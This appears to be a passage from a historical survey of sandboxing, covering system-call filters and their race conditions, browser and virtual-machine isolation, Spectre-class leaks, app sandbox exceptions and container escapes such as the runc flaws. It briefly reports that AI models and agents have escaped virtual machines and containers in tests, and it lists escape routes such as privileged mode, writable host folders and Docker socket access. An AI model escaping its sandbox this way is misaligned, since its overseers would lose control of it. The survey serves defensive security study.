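Goldberg and colleagues deliberately kept Janus out of the kernel. Users could install it without an administrator, and a bug in it could not make the rest of the system less secure. Later versions gave up part of this advantage because debugging facilities, especially on Linux, proved a poor basis for security. These versions added a small kernel module to intercept system calls but left an ordinary process to decide which to allow.

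Systrace, which came with the operating systems OpenBSD and NetBSD, had a similar design. In *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (2003), Provos tried to make policies easier to write. Systrace could record what a program did during a training run and permit the same actions later. If the program then tried something new, Systrace could block it or prompt the user. One company used Systrace to confine over 200 users, with policies for about 250 applications. These policies allowed an average of 71 system calls, out of the several hundred a Unix system usually has.

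Provos acknowledged that if the program misbehaves during the training run, the policy will permit the misbehaviour. If the run is too short, the policy will leave out things the program legitimately needs, and the user will have to answer questions about them.

### Five problems with filters

Tal Garfinkel worked on Janus for several years and kept finding mistakes in it. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) sorts them into five kinds.

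The first was *copying the operating system's behaviour wrongly*. A filter has to interpret a request before it can judge it, and Janus used its own code to do this. For example, it recorded which kind of network connection each of a program's reference numbers stood for. Janus's programmers forgot a system call that makes one number refer to another connection, so a program could get a forbidden connection approved as a permitted one. They were experienced with Unix, and various people read the code, but nobody noticed the mistake for several years. Janus also misinterpreted some file names, whose meaning can depend on which process uses them. Garfinkel solved both problems by getting the information from the kernel.

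A filter can also *miss indirect paths*. Janus guarded the calls that open files, but a program that crashes may still create a file containing a copy of its memory. A program can also receive an open file from another process, or ask a system service to look something up for it, which makes the service a confused deputy. Two sandboxed programs may cooperate, one with access to secrets and the other to the network. Garfinkel noted that, at the extreme, this becomes Lampson's confinement problem.

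The third problem, *race conditions*, did the most damage to the approach. A race condition occurs when something changes between the filter's check and the kernel's action.

The fourth was *choosing the wrong subset of a complex interface*. System calls affect one another, so a policy that forbids some and allows others is harder to get right than it looks. Garfinkel illustrated this with three attempts to stop programs from misusing links between files. Forbidding a program to create links to protected files did not help if unsafe links already existed. Forbidding it to create or rename any link failed because it could still rename the directory that contained one. Refusing to open links protected only the last part of a file's path, and any directory earlier in the path could also be a link. He concluded that no choice of permitted calls seemed to solve the problem without making the sandbox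 fragile. Related path-checking mistakes appeared again in AI agent products in 2025 and 2026.

Finally, *refusing a call can have side effects*. Some Unix programs start with full privileges and drop them when they are no longer needed. If a filter refuses the call that drops them, and the program does not check whether the call succeeded, the program keeps its full privileges. Garfinkel quickly found several FreeBSD services that would do this. He advised allowing all calls that reduce privilege, or stopping the program. Where possible, he preferred to give the program a private copy of whatever it was trying to change, so that the filter did not have to refuse the call.

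### Why a gap between check and use defeats a filter

Suppose a policy lets a program read one public file. The program has two threads, which run at the same time and share the same memory. The first thread asks to open the public file, but its request contains only the memory address of the file's name. The filter reads the name at that address and allows the request because the name is permitted. The kernel then reads the name again from the same address. If the second thread has changed the name between the two reads, the kernel opens a different file.

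The filter applied the right rule and the kernel carried out an approved request, but they read different names. A second check would not help, because the program could change the name after that check too. The filter has to ensure that the kernel acts on exactly what the filter checked.

Copying the file name to where the program can't change it solves only part of the problem, because the same name can come to refer to a different file. For instance, another process may replace a directory in the path with a link. The program's memory and the file system are both shared, so the program can alter either one while the filter is checking the call.

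Watson (2007), in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, showed that these races could be exploited in practice. He attacked three systems: Systrace, the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit (GSWTK) and CerbNG, a security framework for FreeBSD. He tested some of GSWTK's filters, inspected the rest, and found at least one vulnerability in 16 of the 23 for Unix. He also bypassed both of the Systrace policies he tried. He made the policy for logging privileged users' commands record false ones, and got the policy that restricted a program to certain network addresses to accept a different address. CerbNG was designed to protect the memory that held each request, but he found faults in this protection and falsified its records too.

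Watson's attacks succeeded every time, even though the program has to make its change at the right moment. On a computer with several processors, the gap in GSWTK often lasted 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles. In Systrace it lasted over 100,000, because an ordinary process made the decision. Even with one processor, the kernel sometimes has to wait for data from a disk, which gives the program several million cycles.

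Provos knew about the danger and wrote that Systrace prevented it by giving the kernel a protected copy of each request. But according to Watson, Systrace put the copies in a reserved part of the program's own memory. All of the program's threads could reach this area, and Watson found that on OpenBSD even a program without threads could replace it with memory that another process could change.

Watson also explained why the approach had looked sound. Such a filter seems to meet Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor, since it runs with the kernel's protection, intercepts every call and is small. But it is separate from the code that carries out the request, so it cannot prevent what it has checked from changing before that code acts.

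### Three ways to close the gap

One solution is to have the same component check the request and carry it out. Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum, in *Ostia*, built a sandbox in which programs cannot open files or network connections themselves. A broker opens them and hands them to the program, which can then read and write directly, so most of its work runs at normal speed. Another thread cannot change the request after the check, because the broker acts on its own copy. The broker still has to open files carefully, because a changed link could lead it to the wrong file.

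This also kept Ostia's kernel code to about 200 lines, compared with 1,400 for the later version of Janus, and writing it took a few days instead of many weeks. The size matters because a bug in the kernel can expose the whole machine, whereas a bug in the broker usually defeats only the sandbox. However, Ostia's broker had to imitate how the kernel handles user identities, which risks the first of Garfinkel's problems. Garfinkel and colleagues knew that others considered this error-prone, but they found it manageable and took much of the code from Linux.

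Watson preferred to move the checks into the kernel, next to the operations they protect. The kernel can then lock a file or process, check the request and carry it out before anything changes. By 2007 Linux, FreeBSD and Mac OS X all had frameworks for adding such checks, and Watson had helped to design FreeBSD's. He claimed only that these frameworks gave programmers the means to avoid races, not that they eliminated them. The Janus paper had already raised the objection that every addition to the kernel may introduce new bugs. Subdomain, a relatively small sandbox of this type, added 4,500 lines.

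Linux's seccomp avoids the gap by checking less. Its original version, from 2005, left a program with only a handful of system calls. Since 2012 developers have been able to supply their own filter, which checks the system call's number and the values the program passes directly. The kernel has already copied these values, so the program cannot change them after the check. But a file name is stored in the program's memory, which the filter cannot read. The filter can therefore stop a program from opening files altogether, but a designer who wants to allow some files and forbid others has to add a broker or checks inside the kernel.

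Researchers still want filters that can examine everything, partly for debugging and partly for security. Recent ones save time by rewriting a program's instructions so that each system call jumps to checking code in the same process. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) examined two of the best, zpoline and lazypoline, and found that both missed calls. The checking code loads only after a program has started, and by then even the command that lists files has made more than 100 system calls. A program can also start another one without passing on the setting that loads the checker. The researchers discovered this when their own test program did it by accident.

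Their alternative, K23, first runs the program on harmless input to find where it makes system calls. K23 later rewrites only those places and uses slower Linux mechanisms to catch calls made during start-up or from anywhere else. In tests with web servers and databases, its most protective version kept about 98% of normal performance, compared with 57% for a checker that used one of the slower mechanisms throughout.

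K23 makes system calls harder to miss, but the gap between check and use is not one of the five faults that Gómez Moreno and colleagues set out to fix. K23 also shares memory with the program it monitors, and they assume that another mechanism will stop the program from tampering with K23.

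## 2006 to 2025: browsers, virtual machines and shared hardware

Ostia's broker, which opened files on behalf of a sandboxed program, was a research prototype. In 2008 Google released the Chrome browser, which put a similar arrangement on millions of computers. Until then, most browsers ran as one program with all the user's permissions, so one serious bug in the code that reads web pages could let a website steal files or install malware. Attracting victims to such a website cost little. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis estimated that an attacker could buy a domain name, a certificate and a server for about $5. In an earlier study they had drawn a quarter of a million visitors to a website for about $50.

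Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) describes bug-free code as almost impossible in a project of Chrome's size, and presents the sandbox as protection for when something goes wrong.

### A browser in two parts

Chromium's renderer, about a million lines of code, reads pages, decodes images and runs scripts inside a sandbox. The broker, about 700,000 lines, manages files, passwords, the network and the on-screen window. It treats the renderer as a black box that takes in web content and returns a picture, and it interprets as little web content as possible itself. To show a website's icon, for instance, the broker downloads the image but sends it to a renderer for decoding, because image decoders have often had exploitable bugs.

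Chromium requires the user's permission to upload a file. When the user picks a file in the usual dialog, the broker treats that choice as permission, without a separate prompt, and records which renderer may upload the file. This permission is broader than necessary because it covers every website the renderer displays and lasts until the renderer closes.

To test the design, Barth and colleagues took the 129 vulnerabilities patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari in the year to July 2008 and worked out which part of Chromium each would have affected. The renderer would have contained 87 of them. Of the 54 that let an attacker run code, 38 would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox would have kept the attacker away from the user's files. Another 11 would have been in the broker, and eight of those came from passing badly checked input to the operating system. More sandboxing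 would not have helped with these eight, because some part of the browser has to make those requests. The figures are estimates based on bugs in other browsers, found by people who were not trying to get past a sandbox.

The design also left two large gaps to stay compatible with existing websites. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with all the user's permissions, because Flash needed to use the camera and microphone and to write files. The sandbox also did not protect one website from another. An attacker who took over a renderer could get every site's cookies, which keep users logged in, and the passwords stored in the browser. Before Chrome's release, Barth and colleagues discovered that a library in the renderer let a malicious page request content from addresses it should not have been able to read. The broker blocked requests for the user's files but fetched pages from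 other websites.

### The kernel beneath the browser

An attacker who controls a renderer can try to trick the broker. In *The Sandbox Roulette*, a 2013 Black Hat Europe talk, Wojtczuk and Kashyap called such attacks on Chrome "complex and relatively rare", though contestants at hacking competitions had succeeded with them. Adobe Reader had a similar sandbox, and the first report of a real attack escaping it came in February 2013. That attack used a bug in the broker.

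Wojtczuk and Kashyap were more interested in the Windows kernel. If a sandboxed process tries to open a secret file, the kernel checks the policy and denies access. But the kernel will draw text for the process in a font the process supplies, because programs need fonts and drawing text seems harmless. To do this, the kernel has to interpret the font, and if the code that interprets it has a bug, a malformed font can give the attacker control of the kernel even though the access rules work correctly.

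Researchers showed that opening a web page with a malicious font in Chrome could crash Windows. The attacker did not have to take over the renderer first, although doing so would have made it easier to gain control instead of causing a crash. Chrome's sandbox did block some kernel attacks, such as those that needed to start another process. Sandboxie and BufferZone Pro, which enclosed programs by adding a driver to the Windows kernel, left much more of the kernel exposed, and an attacker could escape both through one kernel flaw from 2012. Such flaws were common, and the public vulnerability list gained 30 entries for a single Windows kernel component, win32k.sys, in February 2013 alone.

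Wojtczuk and Kashyap recommended enclosing the whole operating system in a virtual machine. They worked for Bromium, a company that sold this kind of isolation. Their commercial interest doesn't invalidate their demonstrations, but the claim that a hardened hypervisor exposes far less to attack than an operating system needs separate evidence.

### What a virtual machine still shares

Security researchers were already using virtual machines to study malware when Google's *On virtualisation* (2007) warned that a virtual machine was usually "just another layer of software" between them and the attacker, and that software with that much code was bound to have bugs.

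Wojtczuk (2014), in *Poacher turned gamekeeper*, grouped the ways to escape a virtual machine by the part of the system involved. A virtual machine, or guest, runs directly on the host's processor, and the processor's built-in virtualisation support has to isolate it. Wojtczuk knew of no successful attack on that support. The core of the hypervisor, which takes over when the guest attempts something it may not do alone, can have flaws, but it is fairly small. He knew of many more flaws in emulated devices, the software that imitates a disk, screen or network card so that the guest's operating system finds the hardware it expects. A guest may also escape through extra services such as shared folders, or through real devices that the host hands over to it.

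Emulated devices account for about 500,000 of the 1.7 million lines of code in QEMU, a widely used open-source emulator, according to Bulekov and Das (2020) in *Virtual Device Fuzzing in QEMU*. When Tavis Ormandy tested emulators in 2007, he found a flaw in QEMU's emulated graphics card. Ormandy and Tinnes later noted in *Virtualisation security and the Intel privilege model* that Xen and VirtualBox, two other virtualisation products, had reused the code for that device. A customer who switched from one product to another might therefore have still been exposed to the same bug.

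Guests also share the machine's memory. The hypervisor keeps tables that translate the addresses a guest uses into locations in real memory, and the processor uses them whenever the guest reads or writes. A disk or network card can write to memory without going through the processor, so the hypervisor also has to switch on a separate hardware check for devices. Wojtczuk found that DeepSafe, a security product that ran beneath Windows to watch for malware, had left this check off, so a compromised copy of Windows could have used the disk to overwrite DeepSafe.

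A flaw in VirtualBox's shared folders resembled those Garfinkel had seen in Janus. The host checked that each file name from the guest stayed within the shared folder, but the check treated a backslash as a separator between folders, as Windows does. Linux treats it as an ordinary character in a name, so on a Linux host the check and the operating system interpreted the same name differently, and a guest could reach files anywhere on the host. The vendor fixed this in July 2014. Wojtczuk advised having the guest do any complicated conversion of names and having the host accept only a simple, strict format.

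### VENOM and the virtual floppy drive

In May 2015, *VENOM* (Geffner, 2015) disclosed a flaw in QEMU's virtual floppy drive, which several other virtualisation products also used. Code in a guest virtual machine could write past the end of the memory allocated for the drive's data, and might then run on the host and reach every other virtual machine there. SC Media's *‘VENOM’ vulnerability enables virtual machine escapes* reported that the bug was roughly a decade old.

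Red Hat's *VENOM* warned that systems were vulnerable even if they did not use a floppy drive, which hardly anyone still needed. An attacker needed administrator rights inside the guest, which cloud customers normally have on the machines they rent. According to CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability Details*, no exploit was publicly available at the time, and the main vendors and cloud companies had worked with Geffner to have patches ready by the day of the announcement.

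The immediate cause was a coding error, but it mattered so widely because nobody had reconsidered an exception that let guests send commands to the floppy controller whether or not their owners had any use for one. Wojtczuk had described the same problem a year earlier, using the example of a 2011 flaw in QEMU's support for unplugging devices from a running machine. He thought that feature should have been off by default, since very few people needed it and it exposed everyone.

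He also suggested ways to remove such exceptions once they were no longer needed. A guest needs much of its access to emulated hardware only while it starts up, so an administrator can start the guest, save its state, and restore it with less access before it handles anything dangerous. Another option is to run the device emulation in a separate virtual machine, so that an attacker who breaks it still has not reached the host. KVM, part of the Linux kernel, lets QEMU and similar programs run guests at nearly full speed. *The security state of KVM* (Bonzini, 2014) points out that QEMU runs as an ordinary process, so the host can put a process sandbox around the emulator as well as a virtual machine around the guest.

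### Spectre and Meltdown

Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred processor cycles. Instead of waiting, a modern processor guesses what the program will do next and carries on, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back to the point where it guessed. Designers had assumed that wrong guesses did not affect security, because the program never receives the discarded results.

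Kocher, Genkin and colleagues showed in *Spectre Attacks* (2018) that the discarded work leaves traces. Any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, and a program can find out what is there by timing its own reads.

Suppose a program holds a list of 100 public items, with a secret stored elsewhere in its memory. It answers requests for items by number and checks that each number is no higher than 100. An attacker makes many valid requests, so the processor starts to predict that the check will pass. The attacker then requests an item far beyond the end of the list. While the processor waits for the value it needs for the check, it predicts that the request is valid, reads part of the secret, and uses it to decide which other piece of data to fetch. The check then fails and the processor discards the work, but the fetched data is still in the cache.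 Its position depends on the secret, so the attacker can work out part of the secret by timing reads.

The program's check correctly refuses the invalid request, but the attacker still gets the answer from the cache, using the same kind of timing that Bob Mullen used on Multics.

Meltdown, disclosed at the same time, let a program learn what kernel memory contained on the affected Intel processors. The processor would stop a program that tried to read this memory, but the instructions after the forbidden read could run briefly first and leave a trace of the data. Unlike Spectre, Meltdown did not depend on training the processor to guess wrongly. Operating system makers stopped the attack by removing kernel memory from the addresses a program can refer to. This did not stop Spectre, which Kocher and colleagues demonstrated on Intel and AMD processors and on ARM-based phone chips.

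"Spectre Attacks: Exploiting Speculative Execution" included a JavaScript version of the attack that read the memory of the browser process running it. A Chrome renderer could hold pages from several websites at once, so a malicious page might read data from the others without exploiting a bug in the browser.

### One website per process

Browser makers first tried to deny scripts an accurate clock, much as Lipner had suggested for timing channels in 1975. They made their timers coarser, in some cases to a whole millisecond, and added random variation. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) explains why Chrome's developers did not think this was enough. A script can construct a precise timer in many ways, or amplify the effect until a coarse timer can detect it. Legitimate web applications also need accurate time. Browser makers also tried changing how JavaScript was compiled to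 keep speculation from reaching forbidden data. This slowed some workloads by up to 15%, and researchers kept discovering attack variants that it didn't cover.

Site isolation is designed on the assumption that a script may be able to read everything in its own process. Each renderer therefore handles pages from only one website, even if a page displays a frame from another site, and the broker keeps other sites' sensitive data out of it. Chrome's developers began this work before anyone knew of Spectre, to add the protection between websites that the 2008 design lacked. It took almost 450,000 lines of code. Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018) announced that Chrome 67 had turned it on for desktop computers. Chrome 77 brought a more limited form to phones, covering sites that users log into, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*.

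In October 2018 Reis and colleagues compared equal groups of Windows users with and without site isolation. At the median, site isolation raised the number of renderers from 4.4 to 6.2 and the browser's total memory use from 610 to 685 megabytes, though each renderer was smaller. Across the range of users, they report that memory use increased by 9 to 13%. The time before a page first showed content increased by at most 2.25%. Chrome's developers accepted these increases and, with site isolation in place, removed the compiler changes and gave scripts their precise timers back.

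Site isolation also helped against ordinary bugs. Chrome had received nine reports in six months of ways to bypass the rule that separates websites. After site isolation arrived, Chrome received only two more by the time of the paper, and site isolation reduced the harm from both. Researchers then turned to what it did not cover, such as images and media. Web pages may include these from other sites, so the broker lets them through, and 14 of the later bugs allowed an attacker to steal them.

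### Leaks between virtual machines and their hosts

Site isolation relies on the kernel and the processor to keep processes apart. Cloud companies depend on the processor even more, because unrelated customers run virtual machines on the same hardware.

New processors include fixes for many of these flaws, but older ones need software and firmware measures. Thorough measures are slow, so companies tend to use narrower ones that block the known attacks but leave the underlying cause in place. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues tested this approach in *Rain* (2025), using L1 Terminal Fault, an Intel flaw discovered in January 2018 that lets a guest speculatively read whatever is in the processor core's fastest cache. Cloud companies had responded by emptying that cache before a guest runs and by not running mutually distrusting guests on the same core at the same time.

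However, the hypervisor could still run on the same core as a guest. The researchers found a piece of hypervisor code that a guest could make speculatively load data of the guest's choice into the cache. Developers regarded such code as harmless because it had no way to send the data anywhere, but the 2018 flaw provided one. On Google's cloud, the researchers extracted a web server's encryption key from another virtual machine in an average of 15 hours. They had Google's permission, and all the virtual machines on the computer were their own.

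The same method worked less well on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's hypervisor has no ready access to customers' sensitive data, so the researchers obtained only unimportant data about the host. Linux developers removed the code that the attack relied on, and Google added a deeper defence.

Another case that year, VMScape, let a guest read the memory of QEMU, the emulator running on its host. The fault was in the branch predictor, the part of the processor that guesses where a program will go next. *CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes ETH Zurich researchers' finding that no AMD Zen processor's predictor could distinguish a guest's code from the host's. Some Intel processors had related gaps. A guest could therefore train the predictor to guess wrongly while QEMU was running, which made QEMU leak its data.

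Linux already protected programs from each other's influence on the predictor, but only when switching between processes. QEMU can take over from its guest without such a switch, so the protection did not apply. Linux now clears the predictor before QEMU first runs after a guest. Xen was not affected because it passes device requests through a queue, and the emulator is much less likely to run next on the same processor.

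Semiconductor Engineering reports that the attack read 32 bytes a second, and OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that it took about 18 minutes to extract a disk encryption key. At that speed a 256-bit key takes one second to read, so most of the 18 minutes must have been spent preparing the attack and finding the key. Kaspersky, a security company, considered a real attack on modern servers unlikely, partly because some AMD processors can encrypt a guest's memory. VUSec's *Training Solo* describes faster attacks, which read kernel memory on recent Intel processors at up to 17 kilobytes a second. These attacks use the kernel's own code to mistrain the predictor, so they would work even if the processor separated guest and host perfectly.

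### How rare and costly escapes became

The sandboxes still made attacks harder. A website that once needed a single bug to install malware on a computer now usually needs two, one to take over the renderer and another to get out of it. Wojtczuk argued that escaping from a virtual machine was harder still, because the host arranges its memory unpredictably and an attacker normally needs one flaw to discover the layout and a second to break out. Most of the escapes he knew of had worked only because that protection was missing or incomplete. Wilhelm (2021) believed his was the first public account of an escape from KVM that did not depend on a bug in QEMU or a similar program. Many people had a reason to look for one, since nearly all the large cloud companies except Microsoft used KVM.

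Prices also suggest that escapes are valuable. Google paid over $150,000 for the L1 Terminal Fault attack, the most its cloud reward programme had ever paid. But that was a reward for reporting a flaw, and criminals or governments may pay more or less. The amount also doesn't measure how much work the next escape will take.

Some evidence suggests that finding flaws takes less work than their rarity implies. A team at the Chinese company Qihoo 360 built a tool that sends virtual devices large amounts of unusual input. In three months it found nine previously unknown flaws in QEMU and two in VMware Workstation, according to HITB's *Virtualization System Vulnerability Discovery Framework*. Henderson's *Selective Dynamic Analysis of Virtualized Whole-System Guest Environments* describes automated tests of 18 of QEMU's virtual devices, which found bugs in six. More than 80% of the crashes and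 hangs appeared on the first day. Turning a crash into a working escape was much harder and took scarce experts. Of the obstacles to an escape, this shortage of experts is the least likely to last, since AI agents have now escaped from virtual machines in tests.

Low counts of real attacks are also hard to interpret because, as Lampson remarked, a leak generally leaves no sign. Google and Amazon both told Hertogh and colleagues that their monitoring had not detected the experiments, even though the companies knew when and where they would take place.

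The argument that an attacker must chain several flaws holds only if each layer requires a separate flaw. The malformed font skipped a layer by letting a web page reach the kernel without first taking over the renderer. Wojtczuk called an operating system's sandbox inside a virtual machine "a pure gain" on three conditions: an attacker can reach the hypervisor only after breaking the guest's kernel, the virtual machine's own drivers do not weaken that kernel, and the guest contains nothing valuable. A malware analyst can meet the third condition by using an empty machine, but the owner of a desktop agent cannot, because the agent needs the user's files.

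## 2007 to 2025: exceptions in app sandboxes and containers

A bare sandbox is too restrictive for the vast majority of apps, so the operating system needs ways to relax it, as The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026) explains. An image editor, for example, needs access to the user's pictures. Apple, the Linux desktop projects and the makers of container software all provide ways to grant such exceptions. Many escapes from these sandboxes rely on an overbroad exception rather than a bug.

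### Entitlements on the Mac

Apple added a sandbox to Mac OS X in 2007, but developers could configure it only in an undocumented language, and hardly anyone outside Apple used it. *State of the Sandbox* (Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues, 2019) describes how Apple gave other developers a simpler version, the App Sandbox, in 2011. Since June 2012 Apple has required it for new apps in the Mac App Store, but not for apps distributed elsewhere.

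A sandboxed app starts with a private folder and no access to the user's files, the network, the camera or the microphone. The developer can request some of this access by adding entitlements, entries in the app that each name something it may do. Apple documents about 50 of them. The app's digital signature covers the list of entitlements, so later additions can be detected, and Apple's reviewers may ask why an app needs a particular one. When the app starts, the system turns the list into a detailed profile, and the kernel checks the app's requests against it.

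The most common file entitlement is fairly narrow. The system shows an Open or Save dialog that runs outside the app, and the app gets access only to what the user picks. Other entitlements give an app access to a whole folder, such as Downloads or Pictures.

Blochberger and colleagues collected 8,366 free apps from the Mac App Store, about a quarter of the store's apps, and 4,672 from MacUpdate, an independent download site. They launched each app and checked through the operating system whether the sandbox was on. It was on for 93.5% of the App Store apps, for which Apple required it, and 10.9% of the MacUpdate apps. Of the 173 apps in both collections, 94 had a sandbox only in the App Store version.

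About 66% of the sandboxed apps could connect to the network, and 45% could read and change files that the user selected. The researchers inspected the apps with the most entitlements and the oddest combinations and found nothing suspicious. But they did not test whether apps used the access they had, so they could not tell how much of it was unnecessary.

Entitlements that are reasonable individually can be dangerous together. A messaging app can reasonably be allowed to read the user's contacts and use the network. If the app is malicious, or an attacker takes it over, it can upload the contacts without breaking the sandbox's rules. Apple's developer documentation explicitly excludes deliberately malicious apps from the threats the sandbox protects against.

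Developers can also split an app into helpers with separate entitlements. Apple recommends this to reduce access, and 46 of the 64 App Store apps with helpers had at least one that could do less than the main app. Outside the store, 95 of 110 apps with helpers had one that could do more than the main app, usually because it had no sandbox. An attacker who controls the main app may be able to trick that helper into misusing its extra access, which is known as a confused deputy attack.

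The study also found six App Store apps that had the sandbox entitlement but ran without a sandbox because of a coding error in macOS. The system set up the sandbox inside the app's own process, and when it failed to read the app's entitlements, it started the app anyway. This violated Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Apple fixed the error in macOS 10.13.5.

Apple's *Enabling App Sandbox* refers developers to "temporary exception" entitlements for needs that the ordinary list does not cover. The most common one lets an app control other apps, and 3.2% of the sandboxed apps in the first study had it. Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova, in *R+R*, repeated the study with new samples about five years later and found it in 3.8%. The samples differ too much to show a rise, but temporary exceptions were clearly still in use. Sandboxing had spread to 99.1% of the App Store apps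 and 26.1% of those from MacUpdate. Of the open-source apps, which the first study had left out, 17.8% were sandboxed.

### Broad permissions on Linux

Flatpak and Snap, two systems for distributing Linux apps, put each app in a sandbox. Flatpak gives an app its own view of the file system, containing the folders listed in the policy. Snap has a set of named permissions and turns the chosen ones into rules for AppArmor, a Linux kernel component that checks access to files and other resources.

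*A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux* (Dunlap, Enck and Reaves, 2022) compared the policies of 283 apps available in both forms. The study found that 41.7% of the Flatpaks could escape because their policies gave them access to the user's whole home folder or most of the host's files. A home folder contains hidden settings files, some of which other programs run as instructions. An app that can change one of those files can run its own instructions outside the sandbox. Only four of the apps asked for this broad access as read-only.

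Snap's permission for the home folder excludes hidden files, which closes this route. However, 9.9% of the Snaps ran in a "classic" mode that has no sandbox and needs the store's approval. Dunlap and colleagues did not count Snaps that could overwrite programs in a user's home folder, because that depends on the user. The true share that could escape is therefore probably higher. Most of Snap's protection also disappears on Linux distributions that don't use AppArmor, such as Fedora.

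The person who writes the policy is often a volunteer who packages someone else's program. Both systems have a safer way to open files, called a portal, which works like the Mac's dialog and gives the app only what the user picks. Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions* recommends portals over blanket access wherever possible. But the program's developer has to change its code to use them. A packager who cannot make that change may have to choose between granting a broad permission and shipping an app that cannot open the user's documents. Many apps also depend on shared frameworks, and developers of one, Electron, had been discussing a suitable file dialog for five years.

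Packagers also misjudge what a program needs. Dunlap and colleagues tested apps whose Snap and Flatpak versions had different access to files or the network. The Snap version had too much access in 50 cases and too little in seven. The Flatpak version had too much in seven and too little in 19. These counts leave out any mistake that both versions shared. The Snap of the firefighting game *Mr. Rescue* could read the user's home folder, although the game still worked and saved scores without that permission. The Flatpak of the password manager NordPass had a feature for importing passwords from a file but no access to the user's files.

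### How a container is built

A container combines several features of the Linux kernel. *Namespaces* give it its own view of files, processes and network connections. *Control groups* limit how much processor time, memory and other resources it can use. According to Docker, the maker of widely used container software, these limits are essential against some attacks that try to exhaust the machine's resources, but they do not keep one container from accessing another's data.

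Other features restrict which requests the processes can make to the kernel. Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into separate privileges called "capabilities", which are unlike the unforgeable tickets in Hardy's system. A seccomp filter blocks some system calls, and AppArmor or a similar component adds rules about files and other resources.

In *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security*, Lin, Lei and colleagues examined Docker's defaults in 2017. A container received 14 of the 38 root privileges, and the system call filter allowed more than 300 calls, far more than Systrace's policies allowed for single applications.

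The researchers then took 88 published attacks that worked on ordinary Linux and tried them against containers with the default settings.

| Aim of the attack | Worked on ordinary Linux | Still worked with a container |
|---|---|---|
| Steal information | 6 | 5 |
| Control a program remotely | 31 | 31 |
| Crash or exhaust something | 15 | 11 |
| Gain root privileges | 37 | 4 |
| All attacks (one counts twice above) | 88 | 50 |

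The total makes containers look worse than they were, because most of the 50 successful attacks hit a program inside the container and did not get out. Only the 37 root privilege escalation attacks could disable the container's isolation, and the default settings stopped 33 of them. Docker 17.09 and the attacks, which date from 2016 and 2017, are now old, so the exact rates no longer apply.

How the protections depended on each other is more useful to know today. When Lin and colleagues gave the container one extra privilege, permission to configure the network, the number of successful root attacks rose from four to 11. Some legitimate programs need that privilege. Docker's default filter also allows certain system calls when the container holds a matching privilege, so someone who adds such a privilege loosens the filter too, perhaps without knowing it.

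### Settings that cancel the isolation

A few settings remove nearly all of a container's protection, and AI models have escaped through such settings in tests.

One exception is *privileged mode*, which people use for software that has to manage the host itself. Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, groups them into units called pods. According to its documentation, a pod with the privileged policy can bypass the usual isolation, for example by using the host's network directly.

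A *writable host folder* lets a container change files on the host. Docker can share any host folder with a container. Tenable's *1.6 Only allow trusted users to control Docker daemon*, which reproduces an industry security checklist, points out that this can include the top folder, which lets the container change every file on the host. The container can do this even though the namespaces still work. Even a smaller folder is dangerous if it contains files that the host will later run, as the Flatpak study found.

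The third is *access to the container manager*. Docker's manager, or daemon, normally runs as root and accepts commands through a control socket, a connection point that looks like a file. Tools that build or monitor containers sometimes have access to this socket. A program that can use it can reach the host's files without breaking out of its own container, by having the daemon start another container with those files inside. Docker advises that only trusted users should control the daemon, and a container with access to the socket has that same control, however few privileges it has otherwise.

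No software update will fix these settings, because the container software is doing what the administrator asked.

### The runc flaws

Coding errors have also let programs escape well-configured containers. Most of the best-known cases involve runc, the program that Docker, Kubernetes and similar systems use to start a container. It runs with high privileges on the host and handles files that the container may control, so a small mistake in its code can be serious.

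Sarai (2019) disclosed in *CVE-2019-5736* that a malicious container could overwrite the host's copy of runc and then run code on the host as root. AppArmor's default policy did not stop the attack, but correct use of user namespaces did, because they map root inside the container to an ordinary account on the host that cannot change runc.

The 2024 flaw arose because runc left a reference to a host folder open while starting a container and did not check that the container's working folder was inside the container. A malicious container could therefore reach the host's whole file system. *Another runc container breakout* (Brockmeier, 2024) reports that the response to the 2019 flaw contributed to this one. The 2019 flaw had led Sarai, one of runc's maintainers, to develop a safer way to open files, and runc's switch to it caused one such reference to be left open. Brockmeier had seen no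 reports of widespread attacks using container flaws of this kind, but could not tell whether this was because defences were good or because the attacks were difficult.

The runc maintainers announced three more flaws in November 2025. runc hides some sensitive kernel files from containers, but two of the flaws let an attacker replace another file with a link during set-up, so that runc exposed a file it was supposed to protect. The third let an attacker redirect runc's writes and so bypass the restrictions of AppArmor and similar components. Sarai (2025) acknowledges in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that an earlier fix for a related flaw had been limited. The maintainers knew this kind of attack was possible and had discussed it publicly, but someone reported the flaw before they finished a more thorough fix.

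The 2025 flaws resemble the races and link mistakes that Garfinkel found in Janus more than twenty years earlier. Sarai calls the runc flaws "very easy-to-make logic flaws", and other container runtimes had similar ones.

Settings still affected how much harm these errors could do. To exploit any of the three flaws, an attacker needed a container with a specially prepared configuration, which could be supplied in an image (the package from which a container starts). CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) therefore describes the risk as much lower for organisations that use only images they have checked. User namespaces blocked two of the flaws, and running runc itself without root privileges blocked most of the third.

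In *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes*, Reeves, Tian and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier flaws. They studied 11 programs for running containers and collected nine public exploits that allowed an escape. All nine relied on a part of the host that the program had accidentally exposed to the container. User namespaces stopped seven of them, yet the paper cites a figure that 58% of containers still ran as root.

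### Why exceptions accumulate

The two apps with the wrong permissions fit Saltzer and Schroeder's prediction about complaints. NordPass users who could not import their passwords had a reason to complain or look for a version without a sandbox, while nobody had a similar reason to complain about *Mr. Rescue*.

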